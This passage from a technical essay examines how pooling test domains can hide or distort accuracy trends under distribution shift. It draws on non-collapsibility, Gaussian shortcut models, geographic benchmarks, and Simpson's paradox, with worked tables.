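Statisticians have long known this flattening from medical research. They call an effect measure non-collapsible if its value for the whole population is not a weighted average of its values in the subgroups. Phillippo, Remiro-Azócar and colleagues (2025) give differences in probits and in logits as examples in *Effect modification and non-collapsibility together may lead to conflicting treatment decisions*. The logit is the logarithm of the odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. Differences in percentages are collapsible, so the averaging rule is exact on the percentage scale.

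*Making apples from oranges* (Daniel, Zhang and Farewell, 2020) gives an example in which patients are randomly assigned to treatment and differ in a background characteristic that strongly affects their outcome. At every level of the characteristic, the treatment multiplies the odds of the outcome by 10. At one level it raises the probability from 4.7% to 33.2%, and at another from 88.1% to 98.7%. But the odds ratio calculated from the average probabilities over all patients is only about 1.6. Most patients are at levels where the outcome is nearly certain or nearly impossible with or without treatment, so the treatment can hardly change their probabilities.

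Because treatment is assigned at random, treated and untreated patients have the same background on average, just as weak and strong models face the same mixture of domains. The shrinkage therefore does not come from a difference between the groups. Daniel and colleagues trace it to the curved relation between the two probabilities and to Jensen's inequality.

The factor 1 / √(1 + t²) is also a standard result. *Marginally Interpretable Generalized Linear Mixed Models* (2016) gives the same factor for probit models in which groups differ by normally distributed amounts. *Nonlinear Regression with Residuals* (2022) gives it for treatments that change over time, and adds that averaging shrinks the coefficients without changing their direction. In accuracy plots, the direction is guaranteed to stay the same only when the domains share a slope. When slopes differ in sign, the direction of the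 pooled trend depends on the weights and levels.

Phillippo and colleagues show that when a treatment's effect differs between subgroups, averaging effects and averaging probabilities can rank treatments differently. Model rankings can differ in the same way. Suppose model M has accuracies of 50% and 99.9% in two equally large domains, and model N has 70% and 98%. M has the higher average probit, 1.55 against 1.29, but N has the higher pooled accuracy, 84% against 75%. Averaging domain slopes on the probit scale therefore doesn't give the pooled trend, because it gives great weight to small changes in domains where accuracy is already near 100%.

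### Where the difficulty model fails

Recht and colleagues stressed that their model "should not be seen as the true explanation". Its most doubtful assumption is that every image becomes easier as models improve. That assumption fails for images on which better models do worse, and for a whole group when minority accuracy falls, as in the experiments of Liang and colleagues.

In *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, Mania and Sra (2020) compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs and measured the share of images that the weaker model got right and the stronger one got wrong. This share was below 9% for every pair and below 5% for 76% of pairs, and it was smaller when the two models were further apart in accuracy. Some of these cases are due to chance, which the difficulty model allows for, so the figures are an upper limit on the accuracy that the stronger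 model loses on images that are harder for it than for the weaker model.

A loss of 5% is small compared with the whole test set but may be large compared with the gain in accuracy. If accuracy rises from 70% to 75% and the stronger model gets 5% of the test images wrong that the weaker model got right, it must newly get 10% right. If all the lost images came from a domain that makes up a tenth of the test set, accuracy there could fall by 50 points.

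Models largely agree on which images are hard. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) found that two ImageNet models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images on average, compared with 62% if their errors were independent. Much of this agreement comes from very easy and very hard images. In *Trivial or Impossible*, Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021) compared 11 very different models and found that 46.0% of ImageNet test images were "trivial", meaning at most one model got them wrong. Another 11.5% were "impossible", meaning at most one model got them right. Only the remaining 42.5% could account for most of the differences between models.

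This pattern does not rule out normally distributed difficulty, since a wide enough normal spread also puts most images at the extremes. But when Meding and colleagues removed the trivial and impossible images, the agreement between many pairs of models fell close to chance. A single difficulty scale therefore predicts little about which of the remaining images a given model will get right, and those images determine the slope.

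The good fit of the probit line is also weak evidence for the difficulty model. For the 66 models on ImageNet-V2, Mania and Sra report an R² of 0.988 for a line on the percentage scale and 0.998 for one on the probit scale, but a two-piece linear fit on the percentage scale reached 0.997. They also show that models must lie near a line if stronger models get right most of what weaker ones get right and the shift does not greatly change how often particular combinations of models succeed and fail. These conditions are looser than the difficulty model's. For three models with ID accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, and a shift as large as the one from ImageNet to ImageNet-V2, the middle model can lie at most 5.5 points off the line through the other two if the stronger models never fail where a weaker one succeeds. The limit rises to 8.4 points if they do so on up to 5% of the images.

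## Why domains have different slopes, levels and directions

How accuracy in a domain changes from weaker to stronger models depends on both the domain and the set of models plotted. The features that models use may be weaker, noisier or misleading in that domain. The models may differ mainly in general skill or mainly in how much they rely on a shortcut feature.

### A Gaussian theory of the slope

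Miller and colleagues derive a domain's slope for a simplified task with two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each example is a list of d numbers, its features. In the training source, the features of class y have the average yμ, where μ is a fixed list of d numbers, and each feature has independent normal noise with standard deviation σ. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and predicts the class from the sign of the sum. If w is the list of weights, ‖w‖ its length and w·μ the sum of the products of matching entries, then

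ID accuracy = Φ(w·μ / (‖w‖σ)).

The probit of ID accuracy is therefore the signal in the weighted sum divided by its noise. In a new domain, the signal is α times as strong and the noise γ times as strong. The class averages also move in some direction Δ (a list of length one) by an amount β, so the average for class y becomes y(αμ + βΔ). Dividing signal by noise again gives

domain probit = (α/γ) × ID probit + (β/(γσ)) × (w·Δ/‖w‖).

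The first term is a straight line with slope α/γ. The second term depends on the classifier's alignment with Δ, w·Δ/‖w‖, which lies between −1 and 1.

Miller and colleagues assume that Δ is a random direction, independent of the models. With many features, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given list of weights, so the alignment is typically only about 1/√d in size. With probability at least 1 − δ, a classifier's distance from the line is at most

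(β/(γσ)) × √(2 ln(2/δ) / d).

Their simulation uses d = 100,000, σ ≈ 0.032, α = 0.7, β = 0.5 and γ = 1. The distance from the line is then typically 0.05 probits, and it is below 0.14 with 95% probability. Linear classifiers, nearest-neighbor classifiers and random forests all fell close to a line with slope 0.7, although the theorem does not cover the last two.

Each domain in a mixed test set can have its own α and γ, and therefore its own slope. Three invented domains show the effect on two models:

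| Domain | α | γ | Slope | Model with 84.1% ID accuracy | Model with 97.7% ID accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less noise | 1 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 89.4% | 99.4% |
| Slightly weaker signal | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 81.6% | 96.4% |
| Weaker signal, more noise | 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 69.1% | 84.1% |

With a random direction, the theory produces different slopes but no falling trends, because α and γ are positive. It also puts every line through the origin, so a model that guesses on ID data also guesses on the shifted data. The line Baek and colleagues fitted for CIFAR-10.1 misses the origin by 0.216 probits.

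Both departures are possible if the alignment is not random. If all models have the same alignment with Δ, the second term is a constant that raises or lowers the whole line. With the values from the simulation, a shared alignment of −0.014 lowers it by 0.22 probits. If the alignment instead becomes more negative as ID accuracy rises, the slope shrinks, and with the same values it becomes negative once the alignment drops by more than 0.044 per ID probit.

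### What breaks the line

Miller and colleagues examine three changes to their assumptions that break the linear trend, each with a simulation.

Someone who knows the models can also choose the direction of the shift. The researchers picked one classifier and moved the class averages directly against its weights, with a Δ of length 0.03 instead of 1. This lowers the probit of its accuracy by 0.47, about nine times the typical effect of a full-length random shift, and would reduce an accuracy of 75.8% to 58.9%. ImageNet-A is a real test set of this kind, made up of photos that a particular ResNet-50 misclassified. When Miller and colleagues plotted ImageNet models on it, they followed earlier work and fitted two line segments that meet at the ResNet-50's accuracy.

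Pretraining can also move classifiers off the line, because the additional data may contain information about Δ. In the simulation, the researchers added 0, 50 or 100 training examples from a third source that resembled the shifted one. The extra examples raised shifted accuracy and lowered ID accuracy, and the classifiers trained with each amount lay roughly on a separate line.

Pretrained models form a separate line on iWildCam but not on FMoW. Miller and colleagues conjecture that ImageNet photos, which show objects from many angles, help networks cope with new camera positions, whereas FMoW's satellite images are always taken from above. On iWildCam, the line for pretrained models also depended on weight decay, a training setting that penalizes large weights.

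The researchers also tested ImageNet networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2, a second rebuilt test set, without training them on CIFAR-10 images. The accuracies of these networks fell on a separate line, closer to equal accuracy on both test sets but still below it. Miller and colleagues infer that part of the usual drop comes from training on CIFAR-10 itself, and the rest from the new images being harder for current methods. Both effects lower the line.

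Pretraining also makes it less clear what counts as a shifted domain. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) points out that web-scale datasets cover so many domains that they may already contain the test domain. A single plot can then include some models that were trained on the domain and others that were not.

The third change concerns the covariance of the noise, which describes how strong the noise is in each feature and how it is related across features. The line holds if a domain multiplies the whole covariance by one factor, but not if it adds equal noise to features that had unequal noise before. In the simulation, 490 of 500 features have a noise variance of 1/2 and ten have a variance of 1/200, and the shift adds 1/8 to all of them. This multiplies the variance by 26 in the ten quiet features but only by 1.25 in the others.

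Suppose, for illustration, that the signal is equally strong in all 500 features (with μ of length one), and compare two classifiers:

| Classifier | ID accuracy | Shifted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Uses only the 490 ordinary features | 91.9% | 89.5% |
| Uses only the ten quiet features | 97.7% | 65.2% |

The classifier with the better ID accuracy does much worse in the noisy domain, even though every feature still points to the correct class.

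Such differences occur within a single benchmark. CIFAR-10-C applies 19 kinds of artificial corruption to the CIFAR-10 test images. Miller and colleagues report an R² of 0.990 for fog and 0.940 for brightness changes, far above the value for plain Gaussian noise. Some corruptions therefore have a clear trend and others hardly any, so averaging accuracy over all of them would mix domains that the theory covers with domains that it does not.

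### How a shortcut reverses a trend

A shortcut feature can make accuracy fall in one domain and rise in another. Take a task with two features, each with normal noise of standard deviation 1. The core feature has the average y in every domain. The shortcut has the average m × y, where m is 1 in the training source, 0.8 in domain A and −0.5 in domain B. In domain B, the shortcut points to the wrong class more often than to the right one. A classifier adds θ times the shortcut to the core feature and predicts the sign of the sum. Its accuracy is

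Φ((1 + θm) / √(1 + θ²)).

Three classifiers that differ only in θ, their reliance on the shortcut, have these accuracies:

| θ | ID | Domain A | Domain B | Pool of 90% A, 10% B | Pool of 50% A, 50% B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 0.25 | 88.7% | 87.8% | 80.2% | 87.0% | 84.0% |
| 0.5 | 91.0% | 89.5% | 74.9% | 88.0% | 82.2% |

When 10% of the pool comes from B, pooled accuracy rises by about 4 points while accuracy in B falls by more than 9, so the pooled trend masks a reversal. When the domains have equal shares, pooled accuracy also falls.

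The slope of each domain's trend follows from the accuracy formula. A small increase in θ changes a domain's probit at the rate (m − θ) / (1 + θ²)^(3/2). For ID data, where m = 1, the rate is (1 − θ) / (1 + θ²)^(3/2). Dividing the first rate by the second gives

domain slope on the probit scale = (m − θ) / (1 − θ).

| Strength m of the shortcut in the domain | Slope at θ = 0 | Slope at θ = 0.25 | Slope at θ = 0.5 |
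|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.07 | −0.40 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.33 | −1.00 |
| −0.5 | −0.50 | −1.00 | −2.00 |

As models rely more on the shortcut, accuracy in a domain rises until θ equals m and then falls, while ID accuracy keeps rising until θ = 1. The trend can therefore fall even if the shortcut doesn't reverse, as long as models rely on it more than its strength in the domain warrants. The trends are also curved, so the trend in a single domain may rise among models that rely little on the shortcut and fall among models that rely on it more.

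ColoredMNIST is a real-image counterpart, with handwritten digits whose color is linked to the label. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) uses domains labeled +90%, +80% and −90%, with the link between color and label reversed in the −90% domain. Standard training methods kept high accuracy in the two positive domains and did poorly in the negative one. Adding a +70% domain left a large gap between the worst and the median domain. Adding a −80% domain made the gap much smaller, presumably because color no longer helped in every training domain. This experiment compares accuracy between domains rather than trends across models, but it confirms that the same shortcut can help in one domain and greatly reduce accuracy in another.

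### The choice of models also sets the slope

In the example so far, the classifiers differed only in their reliance on the shortcut. Real models also differ in how well they detect the core feature. Let k be the strength of the core signal that a classifier extracts, so that its accuracy is Φ((k + θm) / √(1 + θ²)). Domain B then has opposite trends for two different sets of classifiers:

| What differs between the classifiers | ID accuracy, weakest to strongest | Accuracy in B, same classifiers |
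|---|---|---|
| Reliance on the shortcut (θ from 0 to 0.5, k = 1) | 84.1% to 91.0% | 84.1% to 74.9% |
| Core signal (k from 1 to 2, θ = 0.5) | 91.0% to 98.7% | 74.9% to 94.1% |

In the second set, all classifiers rely on the shortcut equally. The trend in B has a slope of exactly 1 on the probit scale but lies 0.67 probits below the line of equal accuracy. A misleading shortcut thus changes the level of a domain's trend if all models rely on it equally, and changes the slope if stronger models rely on it more or less than weaker ones.

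When k and θ both change, accuracy can rise even within one domain while reliance on the shortcut grows. In B, a classifier with k = 1.5 and θ = 0.5 has 86.8% accuracy, compared with 84.1% for one with k = 1 and θ = 0. The first classifier would have 93.3% accuracy if it didn't use the shortcut.

The Camelyon17 results of Teney and colleagues fit this pattern. The trends sloped downward across versions of one network but disappeared across ten different networks, although both plots used the same hospital.

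*Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) takes a similar approach with language models, comparing versions of a model from a single fine-tuning run on several shifted test sets. Scores on two shifted test sets tend to rise together because both depend on ID performance, so the researchers computed partial correlations, which measure how far two scores still move together after adjusting for ID performance. For one model, these correlations were strongly positive for some pairs of test sets and negative for others. The same pair could have a positive correlation for one model and a negative one for another. A negative partial correlation means that versions that do better on one test set than their ID performance predicts tend to do worse than predicted on the other. Such test sets differ in more than difficulty, and a model's success on one is poor evidence of how it will do on the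 other.

### Experiments that change the training data

The worked example shows only that a shortcut can bend or reverse a trend. To test whether this happens in trained networks, Liang and colleagues varied the strength of a spurious correlation and kept the rest of the training set as constant as possible. They trained models on CIFAR-10 pictures to separate things of the air (birds and planes) from things of the land (cars and horses). The shortcut was whether a picture showed a vehicle or an animal. Every training set had 5,000 pictures from each class, with 6,000 vehicles and 4,000 animals in total. Without a spurious correlation, each class would contain 3,000 vehicles and 2,000 animals. The researchers varied the correlation by changing how the vehicles and animals were divided between the classes, and tested all models on the same data.

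The curve of minority against majority accuracy bent more as the correlation became stronger. The size of the training set and the shares of the two groups stayed the same, so neither can explain the change. The trend was also curved in a separate experiment with equal numbers of cartoons, photos and sketches, so the curve does not require unequal group sizes. It also appeared with three training methods designed for shifted data and in networks trained from scratch.

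Baek and colleagues showed that, where accuracy-on-the-line holds, the rate at which pairs of networks give the same answer follows nearly the same line as accuracy. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so it can be used to predict accuracy on shifted data. Liang and colleagues found that with spurious correlations, however, the agreement points lay above the accuracy points, so this method would predict too high an accuracy. Networks that use the same shortcut make the same mistakes, which raises their agreement but not their accuracy.

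*Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025) reports an experiment with detectors, programs that find and name objects in a picture. The researchers raised the strength of the link between color and class for buses and trucks from 0.75 to 0.9. Accuracy for trucks then rose by 4.2% on test data with the same bias, but the detection score for trucks fell by 21% on unbiased test data. The experiment shows how a shortcut in the data creates opposite trends. Because the training data changed along with the models, it doesn't show how accuracy on the two test sets would be related across models trained on the same data.

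Errors in the training labels can strengthen the effect. Sanyal and colleagues trained more than 400 networks on FMoW images with five types of building or land use. They made 90% of the training images follow a fixed pairing of region and type, and added random errors to the labels with a probability of 50%. They measured shifted accuracy on the ordinary FMoW test set, which contains later images.

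| Training labels | Did the networks fit every training label? | Trend of shifted against ID accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Without added errors | Yes | Rising |
| With added errors | Yes | Falling |
| With added errors | No | Rising, but less clearly than without errors |

When they kept the label errors but removed the link between region and type, the correlation was almost zero, so the falling trend in this experiment needed both the shortcut and the memorized errors. On ColoredMNIST, networks of different widths also had a rising trend with few label errors and a falling one with many. A shortcut alone did not reverse the trend in either experiment. This is consistent with the example of domain B, where the trend falls because the classifiers differ only in their reliance on the shortcut. Networks trained on clean labels probably also differ in how well they detect the core features.

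A classifier cannot use the true signal to reproduce a wrong label, so it memorizes the error by putting weight on nuisance features, which have nothing to do with the label. These weights do little harm on ID data but make the classifier vulnerable to changes in those features. Sanyal and colleagues demonstrated this with a linear classifier trained on data with 300 features, only one of which carried signal, and 20% of the labels flipped. More training data raised ID accuracy but lowered accuracy on shifted data, because a larger dataset contains more errors to memorize.

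The simulated shift was severe because it moved each nuisance feature against the sign of the classifier's own weight. Every classifier therefore faced a shift designed against it, whereas all models face the same shift in a real domain. The theory of Miller and colleagues does not hold when the direction is chosen this way. When the researchers turned the shift away from the worst direction, the trend still sloped downward at angles below 45 degrees but sloped upward as the angle approached 90 degrees. Label errors therefore make a reversal possible, but whether it happens depends on how the domain differs from the training data.

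With less extreme data, a larger training set can reduce the harm. In a ColoredMNIST experiment in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026), networks trained in the ordinary way on 500 images had 69.0% accuracy on shifted data, compared with 82.0% for a reference network that used gray images. With 2,000 images, the figures were 90.0% and 93.0%, which narrowed the gap from 13 points to 3.

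### Do benchmarks contain domains with a misleading shortcut?

Although shortcuts can reverse trends, standard benchmarks show many rising lines, which Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues attribute to the test sets. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal that models rely on a shortcut, and show that accuracy-on-the-line disappears when these conditions hold. They therefore consider most of the benchmarks they audited misspecified, meaning unsuited to testing robustness to spurious correlations.

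A related workshop paper, Salaudeen's *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, describes one such condition, which is that the non-causal correlations in the training data must either reverse in the shifted data or have a sufficiently reduced signal-to-noise ratio there. In the Gaussian example, the correlation reverses in the domain with m = −0.5 and is sufficiently reduced in the domain with m = 0.3. A small reduction, as in domain A, leaves the trend rising.

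In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Salaudeen says that researchers tend to assume that standard training on very large datasets guarantees that a model will be accurate in use. For better tests, he and his colleagues recommend using natural interventions, which are events, such as a pandemic, that change the circumstances in which the data arise. They also list the few existing datasets that meet their conditions.

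What we can infer about a benchmark from a rising line depends on the models as well as the data. In the Gaussian example, domain B has a reversed shortcut, yet its trend rises with a slope of 1 when the classifiers differ only in their use of the core signal. A benchmark can thus contain a harmful shift and still show a rising line if the audited models rely on the shortcut to a similar degree. The line may also come from pooling, as Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues argue, if the falling part is too small to reverse the overall trend. The audit is therefore stronger evidence that current benchmarks do not detect reliance on shortcuts than that they contain no domain where shortcuts do harm.

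The kind of shortcut matters too. According to *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, the misleading signal is simple and shifts strongly between domains in datasets such as ColoredMNIST and Waterbirds (bird pictures whose background is a clue to the type of bird), while shifts in DomainBed, a set of standard tests for shifted data, tend to be subtle and spread over many features. Reversed trends should therefore be easier to find in datasets that researchers built around a known shortcut.

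### Trends in different regions of the world

Geographic test sets show how trends differ between domains that nobody designed to be misleading. Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023), in *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?*, tested 98 image models on two collections of photos from households around the world. DollarStreet has about 38,000 photos from 54 countries in four regions, and GeoDE has about 61,000 from six regions. In both, the regions contribute roughly equal numbers. The researchers fitted a line to accuracy on each test set against accuracy on ImageNet:

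| Test set | Slope | R² |
|---|---|---|
| DollarStreet | 0.53 | 0.93 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 1.18 | 0.99 |
| ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) | 1.37 | 0.75 |
| ObjectNet (unusual poses and backgrounds) | 1.46 | 0.90 |
| ImageNet-Rendition (artistic depictions) | 1.50 | 0.74 |

All the slopes are positive, but they differ by a factor of almost three. A pool with equal shares of DollarStreet and ObjectNet would have a slope of about 1.0, which matches neither dataset's own slope.

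The DollarStreet line is an average of regional trends. Accuracy rose in both Europe, where it was highest, and Africa, where it was lowest, but almost twice as fast in Europe. The gap between them more than tripled from the weakest models to the best. For illustration, two equally large regions with slopes of 0.71 and 0.35 would together produce the measured slope of 0.53. The pooled line therefore overstates progress in Africa and understates it in Europe, though its direction is right for both.

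On GeoDE, the regions improved at much more similar rates than on DollarStreet, and ImageNet accuracy did not predict the size of the gap between regions. The average gap was 5.0 percentage points for ResNets, an older family of networks, and 6.5 for the best version of CLIP, a type of network trained on images and their captions. On DollarStreet, the gaps were 14.5 and 17.0 points. The pooled slope for GeoDE therefore describes fairly well how accuracy changes in each region, even though the regions differ in level.

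Part of the contrast between the two collections may come from the percentage scale. One network, a vision transformer, had an average accuracy of 23.5% on DollarStreet, with a gap of 17.1 points between regions. Suppose its accuracy was 32% in Europe and 15% in Africa. Even if both regions had the same slope on the probit scale, accuracy in percentage points would rise about 1.5 times as fast in Europe, because equal steps in probits produce smaller gains far from 50%. On GeoDE, the same network had an average of 65.4% and a gap of 4.9 points, so a shared probit slope would give nearly equal rates. A widening gap in percentage points is a real difference for the people in the photos, but it does not prove that the regions have different slopes on the probit scale, which most published plots use.

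The labels may also affect the regional trends. Many of the models could only choose from the ImageNet classes, so the researchers matched DollarStreet's labels to them, pairing "home" with "manufactured home", for example, and "doing dishes" with "dishwasher". Such matches may suit photos from some regions better than others. When Richards and colleagues retrained the last layer of the vision transformer on DollarStreet photos and labels, its average accuracy on that dataset rose to 76.8% and the regional gap shrank to 5.5 points. The gap on GeoDE also shrank, from 4.9 to 1.6 points, although the network had not trained on any GeoDE photos. This suggests that label matching does not fully explain the gaps, and that they depend partly on how well the training data represent the regions.

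On the FMoW satellite images, too, average accuracy and worst-region accuracy both rise. Miller and colleagues plotted the average over all regions and the worst region (generally Africa) for two sets of later images, from 2013 to 2016 and from 2016 to 2018, leaving out models with less than 10% accuracy. All four plots had an R² of at least 0.98. CLIP models with a newly trained last layer stayed close to the line on FMoW, although they had deviated from the line on CIFAR-10.

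In Africa, at least, accuracy therefore rises along with the average. But two trends can both fit closely and still have different slopes, and the worst-region plot does not show the trends in the other four regions. The number of training images does not fully determine a region's accuracy. Oceania had the fewest and Africa the second fewest, but models generally did worst on Africa.

Groups that are merely rare also tend to improve along with the majority. In the datasets without a spurious correlation that Liang and colleagues tested, models with higher overall accuracy usually did better on the minority as well. So a small group's lower accuracy does not by itself mean that its accuracy falls as overall accuracy rises.

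## How this relates to Simpson's paradox

A Simpson reversal is a trend that goes one way in every group and the opposite way in the groups combined. It is easy to confuse with a masked reversal, in which accuracy falls in some domains while pooled accuracy rises. When every model labels the same test examples, only a masked reversal can occur.

### The Berkeley admissions and a full reversal

Karl Pearson in 1899 and Udny Yule in 1903 were the first to point out that combining groups can create or remove an association. Edward Simpson discussed how to interpret such cases in 1951, and Colin Blyth introduced the name "Simpson's paradox" in 1972. Three years later Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell, in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions*, published what became the best-known example, using data from the University of California, Berkeley. The University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*,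 a web page based on a statistics textbook, gives the figures for the six largest departments:

| Department | Men applying | Women applying | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 108 | 62% | 82% |
| B | 560 | 25 | 63% | 68% |
| C | 325 | 593 | 37% | 34% |
| D | 417 | 375 | 33% | 35% |
| E | 191 | 393 | 28% | 24% |
| F | 373 | 341 | 6% | 7% |
| All six | 2,691 | 1,835 | 45% | 30% |

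Departments A and B admitted most of their applicants. About half of the men but only 7% of the women applied there. The other departments rejected most applicants of both sexes. To remove the effect of where men and women applied, the University of Pennsylvania page averages each sex's departmental admission rates, weighting each department by its share of all applicants. The averages are 39% for men and 43% for women.

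Strictly speaking, the table does not show a full reversal, because men had the higher admission rate in departments C and E. Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay (2021), in *Simpson's Paradox*, reproduce a full one from the statisticians Lindley and Novick:

| Patients who recovered | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 18 of 30 (60%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| Women | 2 of 10 (20%) | 9 of 30 (30%) |
| All | 20 of 40 (50%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |

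Untreated patients recover more often than treated patients among both men and women, but treated patients recover more often overall. Men recover more often than women, and they make up 75% of the treated group but only 25% of the untreated group. Weighting the recovery rates for men and women by these shares gives an overall rate of 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50% for the treated and 0.25 × 70% + 0.75 × 30% = 40% for the untreated.

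### Weaker relatives of the paradox

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) describes Yule's association paradox, in which two variables are associated in the combined data but not within any group. For example, people who sleep in their clothes are more likely to wake up with a headache, but the link disappears among people who drank the same amount the night before.

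The amalgamation paradox is more general than Simpson's paradox. Good and Mittal (1987), in *The Amalgamation and Geometry of Two-by-Two Contingency Tables*, use this name for any case in which the strength of the association in the combined data lies outside the range of its strengths in the groups, even if its direction stays the same. For example, the association could be moderate in every group and very strong in the combined data.

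A masked reversal on the percentage scale is not Simpson's paradox, because the domains trend in opposite directions and the pooled slope lies between their slopes. Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay list all 27 ways a comparison can come out in two groups and their total, with a win, a tie or a loss in each. They count as Simpson's paradox only the four in which both groups favor the same side and the total favors the other side or neither. Cases where the groups favor opposite sides are not paradoxes under their definition or the three older ones they compare it with.

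Researchers sometimes use a looser test for Simpson's paradox. Alipourfard and colleagues formally define the paradox as a trend that disappears or reverses in every group. But because social data are noisy, their search program only compares the sign of the overall trend with the average sign of the group trends, ignoring group sizes. If accuracy rose in one large domain and fell in 19 small ones, the program could report a Simpson's paradox, although the pattern is a masked reversal.

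### Why a full reversal cannot occur on shared examples

Suppose two models label the same test set, and each example belongs to exactly one domain. If the model with higher ID accuracy labels fewer examples correctly in every domain, it labels fewer correctly in total. Both totals are divided by the same number of examples, so its pooled accuracy is lower too.

The same argument works for any fixed mixture weights. If model g has accuracy y_d(g) in domain d, and model f has accuracy y_d(f), their pooled accuracies differ by

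Y(g) − Y(f) = q₁[y₁(g) − y₁(f)] + … + q_D[y_D(g) − y_D(f)].

The weights are nonnegative and sum to one, so if every bracket is negative, the sum is negative. If every bracket is zero, so is the sum, which also rules out Yule's association paradox. For a set of models, the least-squares slope of the pool on the percentage scale is the weighted average of the domain slopes, so it cannot be positive if they are all negative. These results hold for any sample size because the equations apply to the counts themselves. Chance differences in a small test set can create false trends within domains, but they cannot produce a full reversal.

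| Pattern | Trends in the domains | Pooled trend | Possible when all models label the same examples? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpson reversal | All fall | Rises | No |
| Yule's association paradox | All flat | Rises or falls | No |
| Amalgamation paradox | Any | Slope outside the range of the domain slopes | Not in percentage points, but possible in probits |
| Masked reversal | Some fall, others rise | Rises | Yes |

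If pooled accuracy rises, accuracy must thus rise in at least one domain, but it can fall in most of the others. For example, if a test set has 20 domains of equal size, and accuracy falls by one point in 19 of them and rises by 20 points in the last, pooled accuracy rises by 0.05 points.

A shared test set is like a medical trial with the same ratio of treated to untreated patients in every group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a theorem by Good and Mittal that this design prevents the amalgamation paradox for differences in success rates and several other measures. The design does not prevent the paradox for the log odds ratio, which is non-collapsible, like a difference in probits.

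### Lines fitted on the probit scale

The comparison of two models gives the same result on the probit scale, because a higher accuracy always has a higher probit. Fitted lines need more care. Their slopes depend on averages of probits, and the probit of a pooled accuracy is not the average of the domain probits. A fitted line can therefore fall in every domain and rise in the pool, as in this invented example with two equally large domains:

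| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Fitted probit slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID accuracy | 85% | 85% | 92% | |
| Domain A | 99.9% | 80% | 96% | −0.58 |
| Domain B | 80% | 99.9% | 96% | −0.58 |
| Pool | 89.95% | 89.95% | 96% | 1.28 |

Models 1 and 2 have the same ID accuracy, so each fitted line passes through the average of their two probits. In domain A, their probits of 3.09 and 0.84 average 1.97. Model 3's probit is lower, at 1.75, so the line falls. On the percentage scale, models 1 and 2 average 89.95% (from 99.9% and 80%), which is below model 3's accuracy, so the line rises. It rises in both domains, with a slope of 0.86.

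This example is consistent with the proof, since model 3 beats one of the weaker models in each domain. The opposite slopes come from the probit scale, which gives great weight to the difference between 99.9% and 96%. This effect requires large scatter. When the points in each domain lie close to a falling line, pooled accuracy falls on both scales.

### Domains with their own ID accuracy

The proof assumes that each model has a single ID accuracy, whichever domain supplies the vertical value. This assumption fails if a plot shows results from several domains and each domain has its own ID test set. Suppose researchers train a weaker and a stronger type of model at each of three hospitals. They measure ID accuracy on held-out slides from the same hospital and shifted accuracy on slides from a neighboring one:

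| Hospital | Weaker model (ID, shifted) | Stronger model (ID, shifted) | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60%, 50% | 64%, 48% | −0.5 |
| 2 | 75%, 65% | 79%, 63% | −0.5 |
| 3 | 90%, 80% | 94%, 78% | −0.5 |
| All six points | | | 0.96 |

The stronger model does worse on shifted data at every hospital, but the line through all six points rises steeply, with an R² of 0.94. This line mostly reflects differences between the hospitals, some of which have easier slides than others. The averages of the three pairs are (62, 49), (77, 64) and (92, 79), which lie on a line with slope 1, while the slope within pairs is −0.5. The total variation in ID accuracy (the sum of squared distances from the mean) is 924, of which 900 lies between the pairs and 24 within them. The overall slope is therefore (900 × 1 − 24 × 0.5) / 924 = 0.96.

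The reversal disappears if we average each type of model's accuracies over the hospitals before computing the slope. If the hospitals are equally large, the weaker type averages 75% ID accuracy and 65% shifted accuracy, and the stronger type averages 79% and 63%, so the slope is again −0.5.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a similar example about coffee and test scores. Each person takes an IQ test several times and does slightly worse after more coffee. People with more education drink more coffee and also score higher, so a line fitted to everyone's results slopes upward.

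### Models tested on different mixtures

A full reversal can also occur when the models label different sets of examples. In the following case, the stronger model does better on both easy and hard examples, but its test set contains many more hard ones:

| | Easy examples | Hard examples | Share of hard examples | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 90% | 50% | 20% | 82% |
| Stronger model | 92% | 55% | 80% | 62.4% |

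If half of the examples were hard for both models, the weaker one would score 70% and the stronger one 73.5%.

This could happen if developers add harder examples to a benchmark every year and copy the older models' scores from earlier reports. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar pattern in baseball, where batters seem to strike out more often than they used to, although they have become better at hitting difficult pitches and no worse at hitting easy ones. One explanation is that pitchers now throw a larger share of difficult pitches.

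Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay prove that as data accumulate, a Simpson's paradox can keep appearing and disappearing forever. A growing test set avoids this problem if every model also labels the new examples, because each domain then has the same weight for all models at every stage.

### Metrics that are not weighted averages

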